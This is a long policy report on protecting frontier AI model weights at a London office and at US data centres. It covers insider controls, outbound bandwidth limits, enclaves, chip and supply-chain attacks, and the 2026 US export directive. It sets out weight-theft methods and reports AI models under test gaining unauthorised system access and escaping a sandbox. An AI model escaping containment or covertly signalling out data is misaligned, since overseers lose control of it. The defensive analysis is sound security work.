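Researchers may start holding sensitive discussions in ordinary rooms. If booking records show that people from the suite keep reserving rooms elsewhere while their own stand empty, the company should ask why. Surprise checks of whiteboards and desks outside the suite will catch some of the cases that booking records miss. The cause may be as simple as a bad video link or a colleague still waiting for clearance, and fixing that will help more than another warning.

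Shared logins are more serious because they make the monitoring records unreliable. If three people use one account, the software cannot learn what any of them normally does, and investigators cannot tell who copied a file. The company can look for shared logins by comparing door records with computer records, since an account that is active in the suite when its owner has not entered the building is either shared or stolen. People usually share accounts to avoid waiting for permission, so the company should also measure how long approvals take.

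Exceptions for home working tend to begin with a good reason, such as an injury or a sick child. Each one should have a named approver and an end date. If the same people renew theirs every month, or a whole team gets one before a product launch, the company has in practice dropped the rule. The company should grant almost no exceptions for SECRET material.

The access list can also grow until it restricts very little. If 60 names become 150 in a year and a third of those people have not entered the suite for months, managers are probably granting access as a courtesy. Any of these habits could become normal between ISAC's two-yearly visits. The sponsor should ask every month for the number of room bookings outside the suite, accounts that do not match the door records, current exceptions and people on the list.

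## Securing the connection from London to the data centres

A researcher in a well-guarded office in King's Cross still works on machines in Indiana. She reaches them through an access path, the chain of device, login, network and permissions between her desk and the cluster. An assessor should check the whole path to find out what each control would stop.

### From the laptop to the cluster and back

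Suppose the researcher at Example AI wants to test a change to the model's chemistry training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 lists ten controls on access to the company's model weights. Most of them would affect her work if Example AI adopted them.

Her laptop runs only software pre-approved by the company. When she logs in, the company's servers check that the laptop is approved and company-managed. She also uses a hardware security key, a small token that responds only to the genuine login page, so a fake page would get nothing useful from her. If her account has special privileges on the cloud systems, she has to log in again every hour.

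Her request then crosses the network to the data centre. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive systems if the request comes from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. Stealing her credentials is therefore not enough. But the rule makes the London office a better target, because a thief who controls a laptop in the suite is already in an approved location.

At the edge of the data centre, a gateway controls which internal systems her session can reach. Other software checks whether her job may run and whether it may use the weights. The job then runs and the results return to London, subject to an outbound limit, which caps the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

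The table shows where each control would probably operate. A real company's arrangement may differ.

| Step | Main control | Where it operates | What a British assessor could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Approved software only | London | Try to run an unapproved program on a staff laptop |
| Login | Hardware key, approved device, hourly renewal | The company's login servers, probably abroad | Try a personal laptop; check that a privileged session ends after an hour |
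| Network link | Encryption, and rules on where requests may come from | Both ends | Inspect the London equipment; try a valid login from outside the office |
| Gateway | Separation of sensitive systems from the rest | Data centre | Try to reach forbidden systems from a London account |
| Permission to run code | Approved code, and a second employee's consent to use the weights | Data centre | Submit an unapproved job, and a request without a second approver |
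| Output returned | Outbound limit and logs | Data centre | Measure the speed of a London connection, but not the total leaving the site |

If the company agrees, the assessor can, from London, run a test at every step. But a refused request shows only that the control stopped that request from that account. An administrator in California might have an account that is exempt from the location rule, and no test run from London would reveal the exemption.

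Exemptions of this kind are common in large companies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the stronger security the company introduced with Claude Opus 4, lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the work still to do. The assessor should ask for a list of current exemptions, with the reason and end date for each. Someone at the data centre should also repeat the tests from inside. This would need the company's permission, because facility security clearance gives British officials no right to inspect a commercial cluster abroad.

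### A second person's approval

Under the system Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs access to the weights goes through four steps:

- She proves her identity with a physical security key.
- She writes a justification.
- A second person authorises the request at the time she makes it.
- The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

A thief with one stolen account would still need to fool or recruit another person. The security team also has fewer events to watch, since nobody has access most of the time.

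Time zones make this harder for a London office. When the researcher starts work at 9 a.m., it is 1 a.m. in San Francisco. If all the approvers are in California, she may have to wait until late afternoon, and she will be tempted to ask for longer permissions than she needs. Approvers in London may be close colleagues who rarely refuse her. Example AI could train a few approvers in London who work outside her team.

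The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least one of the two people to come from the most heavily vetted group. It also recommends technical enforcement, such as splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. An assessor can also check the approval log. If approvers take a few seconds over each request and have refused none in a year, the second signature is a formality.

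### The weight enclave

Some researchers will always have a good reason to use the weights, and the SL5 draft would let them do so without being able to copy the file. It would put every system with direct access to the weights inside a weight enclave, a set of isolated machines in a single facility. Training, inference and the study of a model's internal workings would all happen there.

The researcher in King's Cross would work in a larger research network that surrounds the enclave and has no connection to the internet. She could send questions to the model in Indiana and get answers, but she could not open the weights.

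Only approved code may run inside the enclave. Every program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature that proves nobody has changed it since. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding there. This would affect researchers directly, since they often change a line, run the program, look at the result and change another line. They could still work this way with less sensitive models in the larger network, but a program that uses the protected weights would have to wait for approval.

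The outbound limit is built into hardware at the edge of the enclave, which can't send data faster than a set rate. A software limit is easier to install, but a thief with administrator access might switch it off, and staff can get a setting wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment had an internet connection by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It also notes that OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but they show why a limit on an enclave should not depend on software alone.

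A company must use encrypted physical media, such as hard drives, for any transfer too large for the outbound limit. It may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. To move a new 2-terabyte model from Indiana to Texas, staff would copy it onto encrypted drives and carry them there.

A courier who delivers drives holding 2 terabytes in a day moves data at an average of 185 megabits a second, much faster than a strict limit on outbound network traffic would allow. The drives therefore need at least as much protection as the network. The London office ordinarily has no reason to receive them, so an accreditation could ban from the office any storage device that has been inside an enclave. A British assessor could check compliance without going abroad.

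### Why a slow connection can protect a large file

Most of these controls are standard practice at security-conscious organisations. The limit on outbound traffic is more unusual because it relies on the size of the weights. Anthropic explained when it announced its first version in May 2025 that large weights are harder to steal under such a limit.

Take a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. If each takes up one byte, the file is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A thief using the whole connection could copy it in:

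- 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second
- 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second
- 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

At the fastest speed, the thief could finish copying the weights before the security team understood the first alarm. The team would have six months to notice a theft at the slowest speed, and the company might have released a better model by then.

The limit has to leave room for legitimate output, which uses the same connection. Suppose 500 staff at Example AI and its parent each run 10 AI agents, which are copies of the model working on tasks by themselves. Each agent produces 100 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes a token. Together the 5,000 agents send out 2 megabytes a second, so the limit has to be at least that high. A thief who used all 2 megabytes a second could copy the weights in about 12 days.

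Twelve days may or may not be long enough to catch the thief. The contractors who misused an Anthropic access key in 2026 had a route that stayed open for several weeks.

Staff would soon notice if stolen data replaced all their answers, so a careful thief would take less at a time and need longer. But ordinary-looking answers can hide data, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They propose checking outputs against what the model should have produced, and estimate that this would extend the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) develops such checks further but concludes that they can't close the channel completely, because a server that answers requests has to send something out.

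The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. In the example above, a model of 100 billion parameters would take up 100 gigabytes, and the same flow could carry it out in 14 hours. Thiergart and colleagues accept this weakness and say a company needs other controls if its models are too small or its output is too large. A limit designed for a company's biggest model could therefore leave a smaller but still dangerous one exposed.

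Compression shortens the time further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences, but warns that a thief can shrink the weights before moving them. If a thief could compress the 2 terabytes to a quarter of their size and still have a useful model, the upload would take three days instead of 12.

A thief might also take the weights from several sites at once. If ten sites each held a copy and had a limit of 1 megabit a second, someone with access to all ten could take a different tenth from each. The theft would then take less than 19 days instead of 185.

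Thiergart and colleagues leave the limits open because they depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. An accreditation should therefore specify the minimum time needed to copy a model rather than a maximum transfer speed. For example, it could require that copying the smallest protected model, after compression and through all exits combined, would take at least six months. The company would then have to recalculate its speed limit whenever it added a site or a smaller model.

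The company should also test the limit. The SL5 draft builds on an American catalogue of controls that calls for regular attempts to get data out. Example AI's parent could put a 2-terabyte file of random numbers in the enclave and ask a team to move it to London. The full result would require both the British assessor, who would measure how much arrived, and someone in Indiana, who would record when the alarm went off.

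### How much access researchers would lose

The same arithmetic shows how much a low limit would cost the staff.

| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Agents it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 312,500 |
| 16 megabits a second | 12 days | 5,000 |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 312 |

At 1 megabit a second, 500 staff would have fewer than one agent each. A company that uses agents for much of its research would not accept that unless it could reduce the data each agent sends out.

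To reduce the amount of data leaving the enclave, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the long chain of reasoning that many models write before they answer. If nine tokens in ten were reasoning, removing it would cut the flow to 0.2 megabytes a second, and copying the weights at that rate would take about 116 days. The company could also compress the text. Another suggestion is for the protected model to write only a short experiment plan, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out.

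Each of these saves data but makes the research somewhat harder. If the chemistry experiment gives a strange result, the researcher may need to see the reasoning that was removed. She could ask for that one chain of reasoning instead of receiving them all, but she has to know which one she needs.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings would find it harder still. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, recording them all for a single token would take 2 megabytes, as much as the 5,000 agents send in a second. The analysis would have to run inside the enclave, with only the conclusions coming out, and every new analysis program would need approval first.

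Bringing in outside data would also be slower, because the SL5 draft requires it to be held in a separate staging area and screened for planted content that could corrupt the model. A researcher who found a useful chemistry dataset on a public website might not be able to use it that day. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video calls in the rooms staff connect from, so she would have to leave the suite to talk to her colleagues in California.

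A London office would benefit from a separate speed limit on its own connection. If 60 of the 500 staff work in King's Cross, their 600 agents need only 0.24 megabytes a second. At that speed, the weights would take about 96 days to reach London, compared with 12 days at the whole company's rate. The limit would not slow the researchers' normal work, and an assessor could measure the speed from the London end. The data centre should apply the limit as well, because a thief inside the London office might tamper with the equipment there.

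No practical bandwidth limit would protect algorithmic insights, because a ten-page training recipe takes up about 30,000 bytes and would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in a quarter of a second. Passwords and encryption keys that could open other systems are even smaller.

An outbound limit also does not stop people from misusing a model without copying it. A dangerous answer may be only a few thousand bytes long, and a limit designed to stop terabytes would let it through. The Next Web reports that, for 11 months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on platforms through which roughly 50,000 people had access to its models.

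### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has described its limits on outbound data but has not published the speeds. In May 2025 it called the limits preliminary, and expected them eventually to be low enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. In February 2026 it said only that they made a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". This weaker claim suggests that the company had not yet reached its goal.

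By August 2026 Anthropic had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data could leave only by routes the company had approved. It had also reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to systems that hold weights. Both changes came from a company-wide effort that began in April, for which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Blocking traffic by default closes routes the company had overlooked, but knowing that it does so isn't enough to work out how much data can leave by the approved routes.

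Anthropic's treatment of insiders matters more for London. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets the company's security commitments, and Anthropic (2023) logs changes to it. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that this level of security should stop. An amendment that month excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

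Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has continuous access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. A basic insider has neither. If the 60 researchers at Example AI could all request access, they would all count as sophisticated. Anthropic's stated standard would therefore cover a salesperson who tried to steal the weights, but not the researchers, who are best placed to do so.

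The second approver, the logs and the outbound limit still apply to Anthropic's researchers, but the exclusion means that the company does not promise these controls will stop them. Accreditors of a London office would need to set their own requirement for these people, because they can't rely on the company's published standard.

Anthropic's security standard is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. It excludes targeted state attacks and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can exploit previously unknown software flaws. Compliance with the standard is therefore not evidence of protection against a foreign intelligence service.

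### What OpenAI and Google have said

OpenAI has described similar controls in less detail. In its safety documentation for GPT-5, published in August 2025, it said it protected weights with access controls, hardened infrastructure, outbound controls, monitoring and an insider-risk programme. In 2024 it said it required more than one person to approve access to storage for sensitive research weights. OpenAI did not say how fast its outbound limits allow data to leave, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

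Google DeepMind's reported claim to have reached SL2 is less useful here. SL2 does not cover insiders or targeted state operations, and the claim does not show whether the company caps outbound data or requires a second approver.

An assessor should put the same questions to all three:

- How long would it take to copy each protected model through all exits combined?
- How many people in London can use the weights, or request access to them?
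- Who can approve a request, and how often do they refuse?
- Which attackers does the company not expect to stop?

The answers would be sensitive, particularly the first, but the company could give them to a government assessor in confidence.

### Whether a link across the Atlantic can be secured

Data from Indiana travels through thousands of miles of cable to reach King's Cross, and nobody can guard the whole length. Encryption is supposed to protect the data anyway, so that someone who taps the cable gets only scrambled data.

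The SL5 draft requires at least two encryption devices from different companies, placed in a row, at each connection between sites. The data then stays encrypted even if one device has a flaw or a hidden back door. To read it, an attacker would have to defeat both devices or get into the systems at either end, where the data is readable.

The draft also calls for protected cabling in hardened, alarmed conduit for any traffic that leaves an enclave's secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. A company can install this between neighbouring buildings, but not across the Atlantic. The London offices would therefore have to connect to the larger research network rather than directly to the enclave.

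Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several approved encryption devices in series. Their main concern is training one model across several sites. If the connections are unsafe, companies would have to move large volumes of training data on physical media, which might make such training impossible.

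The London link would carry far less data, but a state could also record its encrypted traffic and keep it in case it later finds a way to read it. Answers about a chemistry experiment may still be valuable years later. An attacker who has taken over a London machine could also use the link to reach the American network. Encryption does not prevent this, because the machine's traffic is encrypted like any other machine's.

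Thiergart and colleagues note that the American government and its contractors can use encryption devices certified to a higher standard than the one in the draft, and that these may be preferable if a company can get them. Example AI would need the American government's agreement to use them in London. The draft also leaves open how a company should keep its connection running if its encryption devices fail, because they are designed to cut the link when that happens. Without a solution, a failure could stop all 60 researchers from working.

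Companies may not build such isolated networks soon. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection, and described its outbound limits as a step in that direction. By May 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said that early discussions had left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years. Anthropic still planned to finish the first phase of a related project by 30 September. The project includes a mock secure research environment, which should give a better idea of how much work researchers can do under such conditions.

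The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, so its plan is compatible with Anthropic's doubts. But Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The weights could therefore become much more valuable at least a year before the isolated networks are ready. Until those networks are ready, London researchers will probably connect through ordinary company networks, with approvals and limits on outbound data that British officials can only partly test.

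If the doubt about long-distance links is justified, a company that wanted SL5 protection would have to stop remote access to its most sensitive models. Researchers in King's Cross could work on weaker models, or fly to America when they needed the protected ones. The company might instead accept a lower security level for the London link, but that would expose the enclave in Indiana to anyone who could get through the link.

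## Securing the American data centres, and who has the authority to do it

The researcher in King's Cross relies on a building in Indiana that no British inspector can enter without permission. A foreign state with a technician in that building could attack the weights without touching anything in London. Protecting the weights there requires special construction, better chips and closely checked suppliers, and some of that work takes years. The AI companies and their landlords control the buildings. The American government can control who uses the models, and in June 2026 it shut out every foreign employee of Anthropic.

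### Attacks that begin at the data centre

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for the American government, reprints RAND's catalogue of attacks on model weights. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, adds weaknesses found in large training clusters. The table combines both with the SL5 draft. None of the attacks needs a London login, device or employee, so accrediting London offices would not stop them.

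| Attack | What the attacker could get | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up radio signals or changes in power use from the machines | Encryption keys and other secrets | Shielded building and racks |
| Tapping the cables between chips | Weights as they move around the cluster | Encrypted links between chips |
| Opening a chip, or reading its memory, while it runs | Unencrypted weights | Tamper protection |
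| Altering equipment before delivery | Hidden access that could last for years | Supplier checks and tests on arrival |
| Taking over the network that manages the servers | Control of much of the cluster | A separate, closely guarded management network |
| Copying or altering a stored checkpoint | A working model, or a way to sabotage one | Strict access to storage, and checks for changes |
| Bribing a site technician | Physical access to the machines | Vetting, escorts and two-person rules |

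Some of these attacks would do a company little immediate harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in an AI system to use in a war. The back door would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for a defence, and if it did pay, it would fall behind any rival that didn't.

### The building and the racks

Thiergart and colleagues base their rules for data centres on ICD 705, the American government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They require the same sealed walls, mantraps and alarms at a data centre in Indiana as at a London office. Outside the sealed area, they want further layers such as fences and controlled zones, so that guards have several chances to catch an intruder. These layers affect which site a company chooses and how it lays out the buildings, so they are hard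 to add afterwards.

The racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, need their own shielding against stray radio signals if the servers process the protected weights. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary these signals to send messages out. They call for racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, so that only one ten-billionth of the power escapes. The building's shielding provides a second barrier.

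A British assessor could not determine from a data centre's existing certificates whether it has any of this. FAI reviewed widely used security standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and found that they were not designed for AI training. Outside classified work, current data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against stray signals. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a capable state's top-priority operations.

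### Where present chips fall short

An AI chip normally takes instructions from an ordinary processor in the same server, called the host. Someone who takes over the host may be able to read the weights in the AI chip's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to be able to block the host from reading the weights. The weights would reach the chip encrypted, and only the chip would decrypt them. It would encrypt data again before sending it to the host or over a cable to another chip.

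The manufacturer would also give each chip a secret identity. The chip could use it to prove to other machines that it was genuine and running approved software, so the company would not have to rely on the host's assurance.

Commercial chips did not yet do all this when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can isolate their memory and check their code, but they depend on a protected area of the host processor to do so. A flaw in the host could therefore expose the weights. Chip makers also do not design against physical attacks, such as one by a technician who has tools and a few minutes alone with the hardware.

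Even approved programs can leak weights when used in combination. For example, one program might copy part of the weights into temporary memory, and another might send whatever is in that memory to an engineer as a test result. A reviewer might reasonably approve each program, but running one after the other would send the engineer part of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

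Researchers have described two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the need to trust the host computer by using the chip's built-in software to verify the sequence of tasks. A company could instead merge its operations into larger programs and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. This would not require a chip maker's help, but it would make the company's software more complicated.

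Most of the other features have to be in the chip's design before the maker sends it to the factory, so a customer who asks for them once the chips are on sale has to wait for a later generation. Google designs its own chips and can set its own priorities, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to rely more on persuading their suppliers.

Buyers also have to check that the features work. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery. The testers would try to read a chip's memory from the host, check that the chip can prove its identity, and try to load unsigned software, which it should reject. A British assessor could ask for the results without visiting a data centre in Indiana.

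### Suppliers and the network inside the cluster

A cluster contains equipment from many companies, and an attacker needs only one weak supplier to get in. Under the SL5 draft, a company lists its suppliers by how critical they are, keeps a list of approved manufacturers, and inspects parts for counterfeits and signs of tampering. It also extends its security terms to its suppliers' own suppliers, and further down the chain where necessary. Where possible, it avoids depending on a single supplier.

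That last rule is hard to follow for AI chips. FAI points out that few companies make them, so buyers have little bargaining power. A developer that refuses to buy from a supplier with weak security may have no other supplier to turn to.

Each server also has a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets staff restart or repair the server remotely. The controllers share a management network with the systems that update software and assign jobs. An attacker who gets into one part of that network may be able to spread across the cluster. FAI recommends isolating the network and giving it the highest level of protection.

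Ordinary monitoring is less useful inside the cluster. Most companies inspect data as it enters or leaves the building, but in a training cluster the heaviest traffic is between the chips and moves too fast for normal inspection equipment. When an alarm goes off, stopping the machines is expensive. Anthropic's six-year lease at the Monarch campus, for example, works out at about $20 million a day. A manager who isn't sure the alarm is real will be reluctant to shut down a site like that.

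FAI based its analysis on data centres with one owner and one tenant, and warns that other arrangements are more complicated. Anthropic and OpenAI use several sites that belong to another company. Until there is a standard for AI data centres, FAI recommends adapting the strictest version of NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls on which the SL5 draft is based. A British assessor and an American auditor could then at least work from the same list.

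### Cost and lead times

There are few public figures for any of this.

| Work | Published cost or time | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded building and racks | Years of planning; no separate price | The site's owner, with the tenant |
| Security features in chips | Years, starting at the design stage | The chip maker |
| Small pilot facility for inference | No published price | The American government, in Nevo's plan |
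| Full-scale SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | The American government and companies together |
| Moving to SL5 once the preparations are complete | Six months, as a goal | The AI company |

Nevo suggests starting with the pilot, which would run models but not train them from scratch. Engineers could test shielding and train staff there before anyone committed tens of billions. In an emergency, the pilot could also house a model found after training to be too dangerous for an ordinary data centre.

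Nevo's figure of tens of billions is large for security spending because it covers the construction of whole facilities, and Anthropic's Monarch lease alone is in the same range. Time may be a tighter constraint than money, since a building that opens without the right shielding or chips may miss the SL5 Task Force's target date even if its owner later wants to pay for them.

### Who can inspect a site or order changes

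The owner of a data centre controls its doors, guards and power supply. If Example AI's parent rents space in Indiana and wants shielded racks, it needs the owner's agreement unless the lease already provides for them. The security terms of Anthropic's lease at New Carlisle and OpenAI's at Abilene do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what either company may inspect. Google can make these decisions itself at the sites it owns.

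American agencies have a limited role in securing the data centres. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly attempts to break into important AI systems, using physical intrusion, unknown software flaws and insiders' logins. Companies would then have to fix any critical flaws quickly. No American agency appears to run such exercises at commercial AI data centres now.

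In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies agreed to have independent auditors assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to stop their AI tools from hacking into systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, adds that the accord covers internal controls and board oversight. Neither account mentions inspecting data centres or protecting weights from theft.

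The accord is voluntary, and an auditor hired by Anthropic might need Amazon's consent to look behind the racks at New Carlisle.

| Who | Can inspect the site? | Can order changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes | Yes, to the building and its own equipment |
| Tenant | As far as the lease allows | To its own software and logins; to the building only through the lease |
| US Commerce Department | No routine inspections known | Can restrict who receives or uses a model |
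| Auditors under the accord | Not established | No known power |
| British government | Only by agreement | No |

The companies could still ask the auditors to check weight security. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), President Trump has also talked about a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, and his AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Officials would learn of a theft from these reports only after the company had noticed it.

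### The directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models available.

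The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model helping with dangerous tasks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

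Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company also said that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its release, and that nobody had found a general way to defeat them.

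The Commerce Department eased the order in stages. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the exemption letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. A British researcher in London could then have had permission to use Mythos 5, which Anthropic called its strongest cybersecurity model, but not Fable 5, which Anthropic had sold to the general public.

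On 30 June Commerce lifted the remaining controls, so companies no longer needed a licence to export the models or to let foreigners in the United States use them. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that the decision followed an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted.

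British accreditation could not have kept the London researchers connected. It might even have concentrated the damage in the posts that matter to security, because FSC favours British nationals for them and the directive barred British nationals, among others. If all the approvers for the London suite had been British, none of them could have used the two models to check a colleague's work.

### The legal basis

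Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce often sends such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them. The breadth of this order, which covered every foreigner in the world, had no precedent.

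Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

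The second ground fits poorly with an order that also covered a Briton in King's Cross. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation names particular countries, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for all foreigners, wherever they were and whatever they were doing.

Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous answers and controlling all access to it. Export law applies most naturally to the weights, because they are the technology itself. The weights stay on the company's servers when a customer sends a question, so a rule covering only the weights would not affect ordinary customers, but it would affect foreign employees who work with the weights, including some of the people needed to fix a flaw.

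A model's answers could also count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for making or using a controlled cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers. Justifying a ban on all foreign use would also require arguing that the company's filters cannot reliably block them, a claim Anthropic disputed.

Treating any access as an export is the most doubtful step. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Companies still relied on those opinions in June. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

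If the broad reading of the letter is right, it could affect a London office every day. Mayer Brown warns that a company might need a licence whenever foreign employees develop or maintain its AI systems, even from abroad. On a narrower reading, Commerce was only trying to contain the dangerous output of two unusually capable models.

No final court ruling appears to have settled whether Commerce had the power to issue the directive. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce then withdrew the controls, which may have left the court with little to decide. A company planning a London office should therefore assume that Commerce could try to impose such controls again.

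### Britain's early access, September to October 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release, but only when the companies agree. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model. People in Britain feared that Washington would become the only place where officials reviewed frontier AI.

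The reason became clearer two weeks later, when Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and wanted the first review "because they're American companies".

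Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations while it worked with the government to widen access. It is not clear whether the White House made its request before Anthropic decided this. The official described the arrangement as existing policy for every new frontier model, but British testers had worked on Fable 5 before its release in June.

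The White House reversed its request in October. The *Straits Times* reported this on 12 October, citing a *Telegraph* report from the day before. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the same day that early access would continue. Narayan had reportedly lobbied for the change, and was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

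The June directive was a legal order, while the September request had no known legal force. Anthropic, at least, complied anyway. *License to model* (2026), from another law firm, HSF Kramer, had already questioned how voluntary the American review of new models was after the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had lost those two models for 18 days in June, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate in September.

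### Control of access and protection from theft

In both disputes, the American government controlled who could use a model. A letter and a request were enough, because the companies already had the technical means to cut people off and chose to comply. The government did not need to inspect a data centre or take possession of the weights.

Neither dispute involved a theft of weights. The June dispute was about what customers might do with Fable 5 through Anthropic's own service, which the company could switch off. Switching it off would not have stopped a thief who had a copy of the weights. The directive made it an offence for Anthropic to send the weights abroad without a licence, but a thief would ignore that requirement.

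The disputes also provide little evidence of how well the companies guard their data centres. Users in London might lose access in an evening even if the site has shielded racks, tamper-resistant chips and excellent guards. They might also have uninterrupted access for years to weights that a foreign state copied long ago. A sponsor who cares about both risks has to write separate terms for each, because measures against theft do not guarantee access.

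Moving the computers to Britain would not necessarily solve the access problem either. The June controls covered transfers between foreign countries and within a single foreign country, so they might still have applied to weights hosted in Britain.

### What Britain could obtain

A British department that buys an AI service could ask for security terms covering the American sites. The contract could require the company to:

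- name each site that holds the protected weights, and say who owns it
- pass the security terms on to the site's owner and other important suppliers
- hire an independent auditor to test those sites against theft, and give officials the results
- report security incidents, exemptions and changes of site promptly
- give notice of any foreign order or request that affects British users, as far as the law allows
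- keep an alternative model ready for important work.

The last term would have been useful in June, when Anthropic's other models stayed available. A department using Fable 5 could have moved to an older model if it had already tested its work on that model. The contract could not have made Anthropic ignore the directive. At most, it could have given the department a refund or the right to cancel.

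Britain could get audit results from the auditors hired under the White House accord, but it would have to find out what they had examined. An auditor who confirms that a model follows instructions has not necessarily checked the racks or the management network. Officials should ask what the audit covered and which sites the auditor visited before they ask for its conclusions. They may have to read the report in the United States or receive only a summary, since a full account of a site's weaknesses would help a thief.

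Britain has a partial precedent for assurance between governments. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The announcement does not mention inspecting data centres, and the agreement did not prevent the September request. The existing arrangements for classified contracts let American officials vouch for a site, but they don't cover a company's ordinary commercial weights.

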